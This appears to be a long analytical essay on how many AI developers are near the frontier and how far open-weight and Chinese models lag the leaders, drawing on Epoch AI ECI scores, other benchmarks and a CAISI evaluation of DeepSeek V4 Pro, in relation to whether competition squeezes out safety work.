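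In May 2026 Epoch AI's table of models had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, so at least two developers had passed the threshold. An earlier, speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would have added a third, but the newer table had no figure for that model. The table isn't a proper test of the projection, because it also had no figures for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7, which were among the best models of the time. Even a complete list of models above the threshold might leave out some of the best ones. GPT-5 took the top ECI score in August 2025 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of the estimate for Grok 4.

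One of the projection's inputs is a better measure of crowding: the number of models each year that use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. The historical median is three. The number has grown by about 11% a year, though Epoch AI calls the trend weak, and at that rate it would reach 11 in 2030. The pessimistic scenario keeps it at three, on the assumption that only one or two developers keep investing at the highest level. So most of the 200 models projected for 2030 would be far behind the frontier, and would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP because the frontier had moved far beyond that level.

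### Developers within reach of the top score

Test scores are a better guide than spending to whether a developer could take a leader's customers. One way to count is to take each developer's best model and see how many are within a chosen distance of the top ECI score. In May 2026 OpenAI led with GPT-5.5 Pro. Counting OpenAI itself, three developers were within 4 points, four within 5 and eight within 10. In September Epoch AI published new scores for the same eight models:

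| Developer and model | Score in May | Points behind | Score in September | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 | 161.7 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | 154.6 | 7.1 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 155.9 | 5.8 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 152.6 | 9.2 |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | 154.3 | 5.1 | 152.1 | 9.6 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 | 151.0 | 10.7 |
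| Alibaba, Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 9.2 | 149.3 | 12.4 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 9.4 | 150.9 | 10.9 |

On the September scores, only OpenAI is within 5 points of the top, down from four developers, and five developers are within 10, down from eight. The counts fell because new benchmark results for the same models moved some of their scores by up to two and a half points.

With margins this small, membership of the group can be close to arbitrary. In May, xAI missed the 5-point cut-off by less than a tenth of a point, while the confidence interval for its score was almost 13 points wide. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had no score at the time. When Epoch AI scored it a few weeks later, it got 149.7, within 10 points of the May score of the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro. But by then GPT-5.5 Pro's score had risen to 161.3, which left DeepSeek more than 11 points behind.

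In September, with newer models included, the count depended less on the exact cut-off. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5, and GPT-5.5 Pro was less than a point behind. The next six developers were more than 4 points below GPT-5.5 Pro and within about 2 points of one another: Moonshot (a Beijing start-up) with 157.3, Google with 157.1, Alibaba with 156.4, xAI with 156.2, and DeepSeek and Meta with 155.2 each. Z.ai followed with 152.0. Any cut-off from 1 to 5 points therefore gives two developers, and any cut-off from 7.5 to 10 points gives eight.

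Because the September data include models back to 2023, the same method works for earlier dates:

| Date | Leader and score | Developers within 5 points | Developers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | OpenAI, 126.2 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 September 2024 | Anthropic, 130.0 | 6 | 8 |
| End of 2024 | OpenAI, 142.7 | 1 | 4 |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI, 155.1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic, 162.5 | 2 | 8 |

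The number of developers near the top rises and falls. By the summer of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, Google and Alibaba were all within 5 points of the best score. OpenAI then released its first reasoning models, and by the end of the year no other developer was within 7 points. The many-developers premise was well supported in August 2024, but four months later there was a single leader. A trend drawn between two dates, including the one from 2023 to 2026, can therefore mislead.

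Another problem with comparing those two dates is that a fixed number of points now represents much less time. The top score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 a year afterwards, so eight months of progress at the frontier was worth about 4 points in 2023 and a little over 9 in 2026. If the cut-off is eight months' progress, the count rises from one developer at the end of 2023 to eight in September 2026, whereas the number within 5 points rises only from one to two.

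Only three of these developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have held the top ECI score since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Epoch AI notes that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. The followers have stayed close, but none has overtaken the leaders on this index. The selection argument depends on a careless follower doing so. xAI came closest, at 0.6 points behind OpenAI when it released Grok 4 in July 2025.

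Rankings on other tests match more closely for the top two developers than for the rest. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI also led the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models. Their leading models there were the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Meta came third and Google seventh, while on the ECI Meta was eighth and Google fourth.

Moonshot's position varies the most. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, combined four tests of AI agents and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5. They still preferred Fable for their own daily work, partly because public benchmarks are a poor proxy for it. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which tests agents on tax work, Kimi K3 failed every attempt. Even the best models from Anthropic, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Google passed only 3% to 11% of attempts,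 and no other developer's model reached 2%. By that standard, five developers were at the frontier, all of them American.

The ECI count also leaves out some developers. The September table, for example, has no score for ByteDance, which passed 10²⁵ FLOP long ago. The table covers only released models, so it misses any lead a developer has in unreleased models.

### Developers that matter in the market

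People who follow the industry commercially tend to give smaller numbers. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, counted "4 substantive providers" of closed models in February 2026. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the top of the American industry. He wrote that the market for open-weight models was much more crowded, but that only the most successful models found users. He expected many small and mid-sized developers to move into a niche or change their business.

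Six months later Cloutier and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, described an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly", but said that competition now extended beyond it because the best Chinese open-weight models could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion word fragments a day, twice the volume developers were sending through OpenAI's programming interface at the end of March. The two figures are months apart, and volume is a poor guide to income because open-weight models are cheap, but models outside the duopoly are getting a lot of use.

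Revenue is much more concentrated than capability. According to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI companies together earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, or under 2% each on average. Three of the eight developers within 10 ECI points in September were Chinese, so a developer can be fairly close in capability and still have a very small share of the market.

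Whether the right number is two or four matters for the selection argument. In the small towns Bresnahan and Reiss studied, tyre prices fell only once there were three or more dealers. By that standard, four providers of closed models would be enough for strong price competition, and two might not be. But the market count probably understates the pressure on the leaders, since a cheap open-weight model limits what they can charge even if its developer earns almost nothing from it. The leaders' position may also be less safe than the count suggests, because customers who use a model through an API can often switch to another more easily than a town can gain a third tyre dealer.

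### Who left, who returned and who arrived

Turnover among the developers in these counts is considerable. Epoch AI's September table names sixteen developers that released models in 2023. Nine of them have no 2026 model in it: 01.AI, Baichuan, Cerebras, Databricks, Microsoft, MosaicML, Salesforce, Stability AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Databricks bought MosaicML, and some of the nine may still be training models. The table concentrates on models that might be at the frontier, so a company that turned to smaller or more specialised ones would tend to drop out.

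Most of the nine were never close to the frontier. Inflection is the clearest case of a developer that was close and then dropped out. It reported using 10²⁵ FLOP to train Inflection-2 in November 2023, when only OpenAI and Google had trained anything as large. In March 2024 its founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft, and the company turned to selling AI services to businesses.

01.AI, a Chinese start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, was about 9 points behind GPT-4 at the end of 2023, a little ahead of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. By early 2025, 01.AI had given up training the largest models. Stability AI was also within 10 points in 2023, but only with a modified version of Meta's Llama 2, so it was arguably never a frontier developer in its own right.

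Mistral fell behind even though its models kept improving. Its best model was 2.5 points behind the top model on the index in the summer of 2024 and 20 points behind in September 2026. Mistral gained 15 points over that period, but the leaders gained more than twice as many.

Meta fell behind the frontier and then returned to it. Llama 3.1 was one point behind the leader in July 2024. Llama 4 was more than 11 points behind at release in April 2025, and by the end of the year Meta's best score was 22 points below the top. Meta reorganised its AI work into a new laboratory in 2025, and the first model of its new series, Muse Spark, came out 6 points behind the leader in April 2026. DeepSeek has also left the frontier and returned. Its R1 model was second only to OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. V4 Pro was more than 12 points behind the leader when it came out in April 2026, but an updated version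 in August brought DeepSeek back within 8 points.

These returns are a reason to distrust any single-day count of developers near the top. A company with enough money and chips can fall behind the frontier for a year and then catch up. If the many-developers premise is about who *could* build frontier AI, it should probably include such companies even when they are behind. Amazon may be another such company. Its Nova Pro was almost 19 points behind the leader in December 2024, but Amazon has since released Ergo, a much stronger open-weight model.

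The most successful newcomers are xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were all founded in 2023 and were all within 10 points of the top in September 2026. Moonshot got its first ECI score in July 2025 and was in third place a year later. xAI became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, which didn't reduce the number of developers because SpaceX had no frontier model of its own. The latest arrival is Thinking Machines, an American start-up founded in 2025, which released its first two models in July 2026. The better one was about 12 points behind the leader.

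Of the six developers within 10 points at the end of 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still there in September 2026. Mistral, 01.AI and Stability AI had dropped out, and Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta had joined. Newcomers could get near the top throughout the period, but the same three companies held the top itself.

### Whether safety spending drove anyone out

If selection were already at work, developers that spent heavily on safety should have been more likely to fall behind. There is no good evidence that safety spending caused any of them to do so. The departures have more ordinary explanations, such as the rising cost of training and the difficulty of finding paying customers. None of the companies that left was known for unusually costly safety work, but this is a judgement from reputation. A proper test would compare what each developer spent on safety before it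 fell behind, and developers don't publish comparable figures.

Even with those figures, a perfect match with the selection argument would be suggestive at best, because there are so few developers. Three of six left the group between the end of 2023 and September 2026. If departures had nothing to do with safety, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that the three that left were the three biggest spenders.

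Anthropic is the most awkward case for the argument. Former OpenAI employees founded it with AI safety as its stated purpose, and it went from 5 points behind OpenAI at the end of 2023 to first place in June 2026. Long waits before release don't seem to have kept developers from taking the lead either. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and Anthropic may have waited 114 days to release Claude Fable 5. Both models ranked first on the ECI when they were released. Safety testing presumably accounts for only part of those delays, and a leader with more rivals close behind might not have been able to wait that long.

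Anthropic's rise is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which careful developers shrink and disappear. It is much weaker evidence against a subtler version, in which careful developers prosper but burdensome safety methods disappear. Anthropic may have adopted only the methods that hindered it little, or dropped more burdensome ones because it feared its rivals, and a count of developers would not reveal either.

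The table below gives the number of developers under each definition. The training compute figures include every developer known or estimated to have passed the threshold by the date shown, even if it has since stopped. The training compute figures for late 2026 are minimums because many recent models have no compute estimate.

| Definition of a frontier developer | End of 2023 | Late 2026 (or latest count) |
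|---|---|---|
| Has trained a model with over 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 | At least 13 |
| Has trained a model with over 10²⁶ FLOP | 0 | At least 2 |
| Has held the top ECI score since GPT-4's release | 1 | 3 (September) |
| Best model within 5 ECI points of the top | 1 | 2 (September) |
| Best model within 10 ECI points of the top | 6 | 8 (September) |
| Best model within eight months' progress of the top | 1 | 8 (September) |
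| Substantive provider of closed models, according to Lambert | No count | 4 (February) |
| Member of the "duopoly" described by Cloutier and colleagues | No count | 2 (August) |

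## Lag on public benchmarks

On public benchmarks in 2026, the best open-weight models matched the leaders' scores roughly two to six months after them, depending on the index and the method. The second developer to reach a given score did so seven weeks to four months after the first. These lags show how long a leader stays ahead, which can't be determined from the number of developers near the top on a given day.

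### How to compute a lag

A graph of capability scores over time can show one line for the best closed model released so far and another for the best open-weight model. Both lines rise in steps, because they move only when someone releases a better model. The vertical distance between them on a given day is the capability gap. The horizontal distance is the lag, which is the time since the closed line rose above the open line's current score.

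In May 2026 Epoch AI measured both distances for every day from 1 January to 28 May. It computed the lag in three steps:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available that day.
2. Look back through the models that held the overall record, and find the latest date on which the record-holder was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
3. Count the days since then.

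Epoch AI then averaged the results over all 148 days.

The word "significantly" makes a large difference. To allow for uncertainty in ECI scores, Epoch AI created many new datasets by drawing at random from its results, with repeats allowed, until each dataset was the same size as the original. It then recalculated every model's score in each one. If the open-weight model beat an old record-holder in at least 5% of these datasets, Epoch AI treated it as having caught up. It compared the two models within the same dataset, so a random draw that raised both scores equally did not affect the comparison.

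By this method, open-weight models lagged by four months on average. The average capability gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with, the lag grew to six months.

For example, on 28 May, the last day of the period, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points. The record first rose above that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), so a strict comparison gives a lag of 191 days. Under the rule, if Kimi K2.6 beats Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of the redraws, it has caught up with that model, and the count starts on 11 December, when GPT-5.2 Pro took the record with 154.2. The lag is then 168 days. If Kimi K2.6 also beats GPT-5.2 Pro in 5% of the redraws, the count starts on 5 February and the lag falls to 112 days, so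 treating a deficit of 2.6 points as a tie shortens the lag by 79 days.

The 5% rule favors followers, since an open-weight model can count as level even if it loses in 95% of the redraws. Noisier benchmarks would produce more ties and a shorter measured lag, even if nobody had caught up. Four months is therefore close to the shortest lag consistent with the scores, and six months is probably the better single estimate.

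Both figures may still be too low. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, gives longer lags for two narrower skills: six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly.

### Why 8 points looks like seven months

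At the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points corresponds to

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

This is nearly three months longer than Epoch AI's main estimate. The 5% rule accounts for two of those months, because a strict comparison gives six months. The remaining month is unsurprising, because the interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to 6 to 9.4 months, and the frontier advances in jumps, so its pace over a few months rarely equals the long-run average.

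Converting points to months can also understate the lag. On 1 September 2026, Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model, was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, or 4.4 months of progress at the usual pace. But OpenAI had passed Kimi K3's score on 5 March, almost six months earlier. No model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Claude Fable 5 since 9 June, so the gap in points stayed the same while the lag kept growing.

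Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months. The two figures are hard to compare, so they don't establish that open-weight models had fallen further behind by May. Before rounding, the October estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, so four months was well within the margin of error. The capability gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

In October, Epoch AI also averaged over scores instead of days. It measured how long open-weight models took to reach each score that closed models had reached, and gave every point on the scale the same weight. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, until DeepSeek-V2 arrived in May 2024 with 125 points against GPT-4's 126, which Epoch AI accepted as a tie. That wait has less weight in an average over scores, because it covers only a few points, than in an average over days, where every day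 it lasted counts.

The gap also varies widely around any average. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and closed models did not lead again until OpenAI released o1-mini about seven weeks later.

### Why the lag grows between releases

The most recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which uses the same family of statistics as the ECI to put models released years apart on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded its score. He made no allowance for statistical ties.

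Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Its score stayed at 337 points over those 29 days. The lag grew because it is counted from the beginning of September, when Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level.

An open-weight model's score doesn't change after its release, so its lag grows by one day every day, even if the closed developers release nothing. The lag falls only when somebody releases a better open-weight model. Plotted over time, it looks like the teeth of a saw. If each new open-weight leader is *L* days behind at release and holds its place for *T* days, the average lag over the whole period is

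L + T/2

If the lag were 64 days at release and a new leader appeared every 90 days, the lag would grow between releases and average 109 days. Epoch AI's daily averages include this growth, while Raschka's figures measure the lag only at release, so his should be lower even if the two indexes agreed perfectly.

The lag at release measures how long the closed developers had a level of capability to themselves, so it is more useful for the selection argument. The lag on an ordinary day is more relevant to a customer choosing between the available models.

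Measured lags also leave out scores that no open-weight model has matched yet. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. An open-weight model might reach 368 in two months or in a year, but an average of completed lags will not include that wait until then.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was further behind. It was released on 1 December and scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. Leading developers therefore had a lead about three months longer over open-weight rivals under American law than over open-weight rivals in general.

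### One model, several lags

Raschka's lags at release range from about two to six months, without an obvious trend. Applying his strict look-back to Epoch AI's September scores gives quite different results for the same models:

| Open-weight model | Released | Days behind at release, Progress Index | Days behind at release, ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 | 34 |
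| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 | 133 |

The disagreement over DeepSeek-R1 is about which of OpenAI's reasoning models it matched. R1 was released in January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released the first two on 12 September 2024. On the ECI, R1 scored 3 points higher than either of those two, and only the full version of o1, released in December, scored higher than R1. R1 can therefore be read as one month behind if it is compared with the full o1, or more than four months behind if it is compared with the September models.

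The indexes differ very little for Llama 3.1 405B. On the ECI, GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 128.80 and Llama scored 128.97. If GPT-4o had scored 0.2 points higher, Llama's lag on the ECI would also have been 71 days.

The ECI gives the shorter lag for two of these models but the longer one for Kimi K3. The estimates also differ for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put it 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On the ECI it was almost seven months behind. A claim that open-weight models are "three months behind" therefore needs the name of the index, and a difference of a month or two between estimates is weak evidence of who is catching up.

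### How a few per cent can hide months

Some reports describe the gap between models as a percentage, which usually makes it sound smaller than a lag in months. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla's recurring report on open models, puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader. When the first edition came out, Mozilla announced that the gap had narrowed to "just 3%". The September edition also estimates a lag of 4.4 months, which is consistent with the small gap in points because a few points on a leaderboard can represent months of work.

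The main reason, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, is that a benchmark separates models well only in the middle of its range. We can quantify this with the S-shaped curve behind the ECI. On an invented benchmark where a gain of 10 ECI points raises a model's score from 50% to 80%, going from 50% to 53% takes 0.9 ECI points, or about three weeks at the frontier's usual pace. Near the ceiling, going from 94% to 97% takes 5.2 ECI points, or four and a half months. Both gains appear as three percentage points on a leaderboard, but a model that scores 97% makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 94%.

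Single tests can also mislead because models have uneven strengths. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and ranked first in a contest where developers voted on website code. But it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means evaluators would prefer Claude Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The models' developers ran most of these tests themselves, so the small differences deserve particular caution.

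### Whether open-weight models are catching up

In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, noticed that the open-weight lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Dborin fitted a straight line to the lag and extended it to zero, which gave the date in the title of *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on a different index, the Progress Index.

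The title was partly a joke, and Dborin gave good reasons to doubt the prediction. He repeated the calculation on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag had barely changed, at just under five months. The lag on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures had grown moderately. An index will therefore show open-weight models catching up if it gives coding a lot of weight, but may show them falling behind if it gives coding little.

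Mozilla's estimate invites a similar extrapolation. It uses data from METR on the length of task that AI agents can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla found that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. With a lag of 4.4 months, the closed models' advantage is

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

So when a closed model can handle tasks of 12 hours, the best open model can handle tasks of about seven.

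If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction of METR's, and a doubling time fitted to a few models can change a lot when another is added. Mozilla has also long campaigned for open software, although its 4.4-month figure is close to Epoch AI's. Public benchmark results fit a roughly constant lag of several months better than one that shrinks steadily towards zero.

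### American and Chinese models

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the best American models are closed, so the lag between the countries resembles the lag between open and closed models. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. For each day, it took the best Chinese model and measured how long ago the leading American model was last no better, treating scores within 1 point as equal.

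The longest lag is again the wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4, which ended in May 2024. On Epoch AI's newer scores, DeepSeek-V2 was 1.6 points below GPT-4, and no Chinese model scored higher than GPT-4 until Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4's release.

The seven-month lag for Chinese models is twice the 3.5 months that Epoch AI found for open-weight models over nearly the same years. Part of the difference is real, because Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap for open-weight models but not for Chinese models. The rest probably comes from the method, since the Chinese figure is an average over days and counts models as tied only when they score within 1 point of each other.

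More recent scores suggest a somewhat shorter lag. Seven Chinese models set a new national record on the ECI between December 2025 and July 2026. On the September scores, with no allowance for ties, they were 133 to 236 days behind the Americans at release, with a median of 159 days, just over five months. The latest, Kimi K3, had the shortest lag. The lag averaged over every day would be longer, because each model's lag kept growing until the next one came out.

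### Lag among the leaders

A careful leader has more to fear from well-funded rivals with their own research than from cheap open-weight substitutes, and those rivals are closer.

In the scores Epoch AI published in May, four developers passed 155 points within 62 days. OpenAI and Anthropic both passed it on 5 February 2026, with GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Google followed on 19 February and Meta on 8 April. If that were typical, a leader could expect three rivals to reach its level within about two months.

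The confidence intervals are too wide to support such an exact sequence. All four models had intervals that began below 155 and ended above 163, so any of them might not have reached 155. An earlier model might also have reached it first, since the interval for GPT-5, from August 2025, extended to 157.6. Much of this uncertainty probably affects all the models together, so their order is more certain than their distance from a fixed threshold.

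By September, new benchmark results had changed the order in which developers passed 155. On the revised scores, OpenAI passed it first, on 11 December 2025 with GPT-5.2 Pro. Anthropic followed 126 days later, and the other six developers passed it between mid-July and mid-August. Google, third in May, was now tied with DeepSeek for last of the eight.

The same scores give the following dates for other levels. The days count from the first developer's release:

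| ECI level | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | OpenAI, 16 April 2025 | Google, 50 days | xAI, 84 days | Anthropic, 166 days |
| 150 | OpenAI, 7 August 2025 | Google, 103 days | Anthropic, 182 days | xAI, 194 days |
| 155 | OpenAI, 11 December 2025 | Anthropic, 126 days | Moonshot, 217 days | Alibaba, 234 days |
| 160 | OpenAI, 23 April 2026 | Anthropic, 47 days | Nobody by 1 September (131 days) | Nobody by 1 September |

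Some of these lags depend on tiny differences in score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 154.98, and with another 0.02 points Anthropic would have passed 155 after 56 days instead of 126. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.4 points short in February, and Google took almost six more months to release a model that scored above 155. The whole table is therefore a safer guide than any single row.

Even so, the table indicates that developers behind the top two or three took longer to match OpenAI than the May scores suggested. The fourth developer needed between five and a half and eight months. But within a year of OpenAI, ten developers had reached 145 and ten had reached 150, and eight had reached 155 after only eight months. Public benchmarks therefore support the many-developers premise well if it requires only that many developers be fast followers.

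The top-scoring model changes more often than the leading developer, because developers often replace their own models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, which found that GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year. Since then, the top model has changed 17 times, and the median model has kept the lead for about seven weeks. Epoch AI's September scores also show 17 changes, but only nine of them passed the record to a different developer. OpenAI held the record from 16 April 2025 to 9 June 2026, except for 23 days when Gemini 3 Pro held it.

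OpenAI stayed in front for that long by releasing better models. If it had paused, it would have stayed ahead only for as long as its lead over the nearest rival, which ranges from 47 to 126 days in the table, or about one and a half to four months. If the rival did its own research and kept up its speed, a leader using a safety method that slowed it by a fifth would keep such a lead for 8 to 21 months. Yudkowsky's careful project would keep it for 5 to 12 months at most.

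If the second developer adopted the same method, the limit would be the gap to the third. That gap was 84 days at the 145 level, about six to seven months at 150 and 155, and at least four months at 160. On these figures, the two leading developers would have time for considerably more safety work together than either would alone, provided the third was as far behind as its released models suggested.

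## Lag on private tests and in cybersecurity

Most of these lag estimates come from public benchmarks, which can make a follower look closer to the leaders than it is. The questions are public, so they may end up in a model's training data without the developer intending it. A developer can also train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble the benchmark's, which raises the score more than it improves the model's other work. When a developer publishes its own results, it can choose tests that suit its model.

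A developer can't train on private test questions it has never seen, but it often knows roughly what they are like and can practise on similar ones. In the spring of 2026, open-weight models were about 8 to 10 months behind the frontier on private tests, roughly twice their lag on public ones. In cybersecurity, which the British and American governments test themselves, the best open-weight models were about 4 to 7 months behind.

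### Private and public benchmarks

The lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks comes from an analysis of 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. The lag on the public ones was 4 to 6 months. The analysts divided each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of 5%, and noted when the first closed model and the first open-weight model passed each step. DeepSeek-R1, for example, passed several steps 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The analysts collected about 110 such lags and dated each to the open-weight model's release.

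Under this method, a model can lag further behind the frontier on one step than it does overall. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 lagged by about ten months on one step of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, but its overall lag was shorter.

On both sets of benchmarks, the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. The two sets share no tests, so a few odd benchmarks are unlikely to explain the trend. This is further evidence that open-weight models are not steadily catching up.

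The length of the private lag is less certain than its direction. On only six of the 17 benchmarks did a single independent evaluator run every model under comparable conditions. Some benchmarks lacked results for important models, so Claude Opus 4.7 made the first judgements about which comparisons were fair. The analysts overruled some of these, always to include more data.

Several problems could make the lag on private tests look too long. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, and closed models may have been exposed to ARC's questions when evaluators sent the questions through the developers' own services. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, which sometimes set the models up badly. Benchmarks also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky score. However, the analysts speculate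 that the gap in real work is even larger than the gap on private tests, because the leading companies have more paying customers to learn from.

### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

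CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. These are six of the nine results, with the overall scores:

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
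| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | No score | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Public | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Overall score | | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1,260 |

CAISI calculates the overall score with a simpler version of the ECI's formula. It applies the formula to each question separately and leaves out the term for how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. CAISI then converts capability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. On a question that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

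This result depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI weights each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain. Of the nine tests V4 Pro took, ARC-AGI-2 and the cybersecurity test therefore count for a fifth each and PortBench for a tenth. V4 Pro was more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5 on each of these three tests, which together make up half the weight. It was at most three points behind on the three mathematics tests, which together make up a fifth. A suite with more mathematics would have shown a shorter lag.

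CAISI responds that it committed to its suite in advance and didn't choose benchmarks by their results. That rules out one kind of bias but doesn't show that the weights are right. A better defence is that the three mathematics tests are too easy to separate these models. GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100% on all of them, so giving them more weight would shorten the measured lag mainly because its scores could hardly go higher.

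The test conditions may also have affected the scores. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity score from a subset of the questions. It ran the models in a standard agent program with a limit on the amount of text, and a model might do better in a program its developer designed for it. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for reasons like these. But CAISI applied the same limits to every model, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that the model was running properly.

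### What a gap on a private test proves

V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 34 points behind on the private one, PortBench. The wider gap could mean that DeepSeek trained towards the public test, or PortBench may separate strong models from weaker ones more sharply. GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, scored almost the same as V4 Pro on both tests (73% and 41%, against 74% and 44%), which fits the second explanation. But OpenAI could also have tuned its small model towards public tests, so the scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

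The analysis of 17 benchmarks has a similar weakness. The lag was especially long on its three reasoning benchmarks, all of which are private, but the subject may have contributed to this as well as the secrecy. A cleaner experiment would give every model public and hidden questions of the same kind and difficulty. Without one, private tests are better evidence of the size of the followers' lag than of its cause.

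### Eight months or four

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by four months from January to May 2026, half of CAISI's figure for almost the same period. But the two organisations agree on V4 Pro's lag. V4 Pro came out on 24 April, 260 days (about eight and a half months) after GPT-5, and Epoch AI later scored the two models almost level on the ECI.

The four-month figure didn't include V4 Pro, which had no ECI score yet. It rises to six months if statistical ties don't count as catching up. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from which models each organisation tested.

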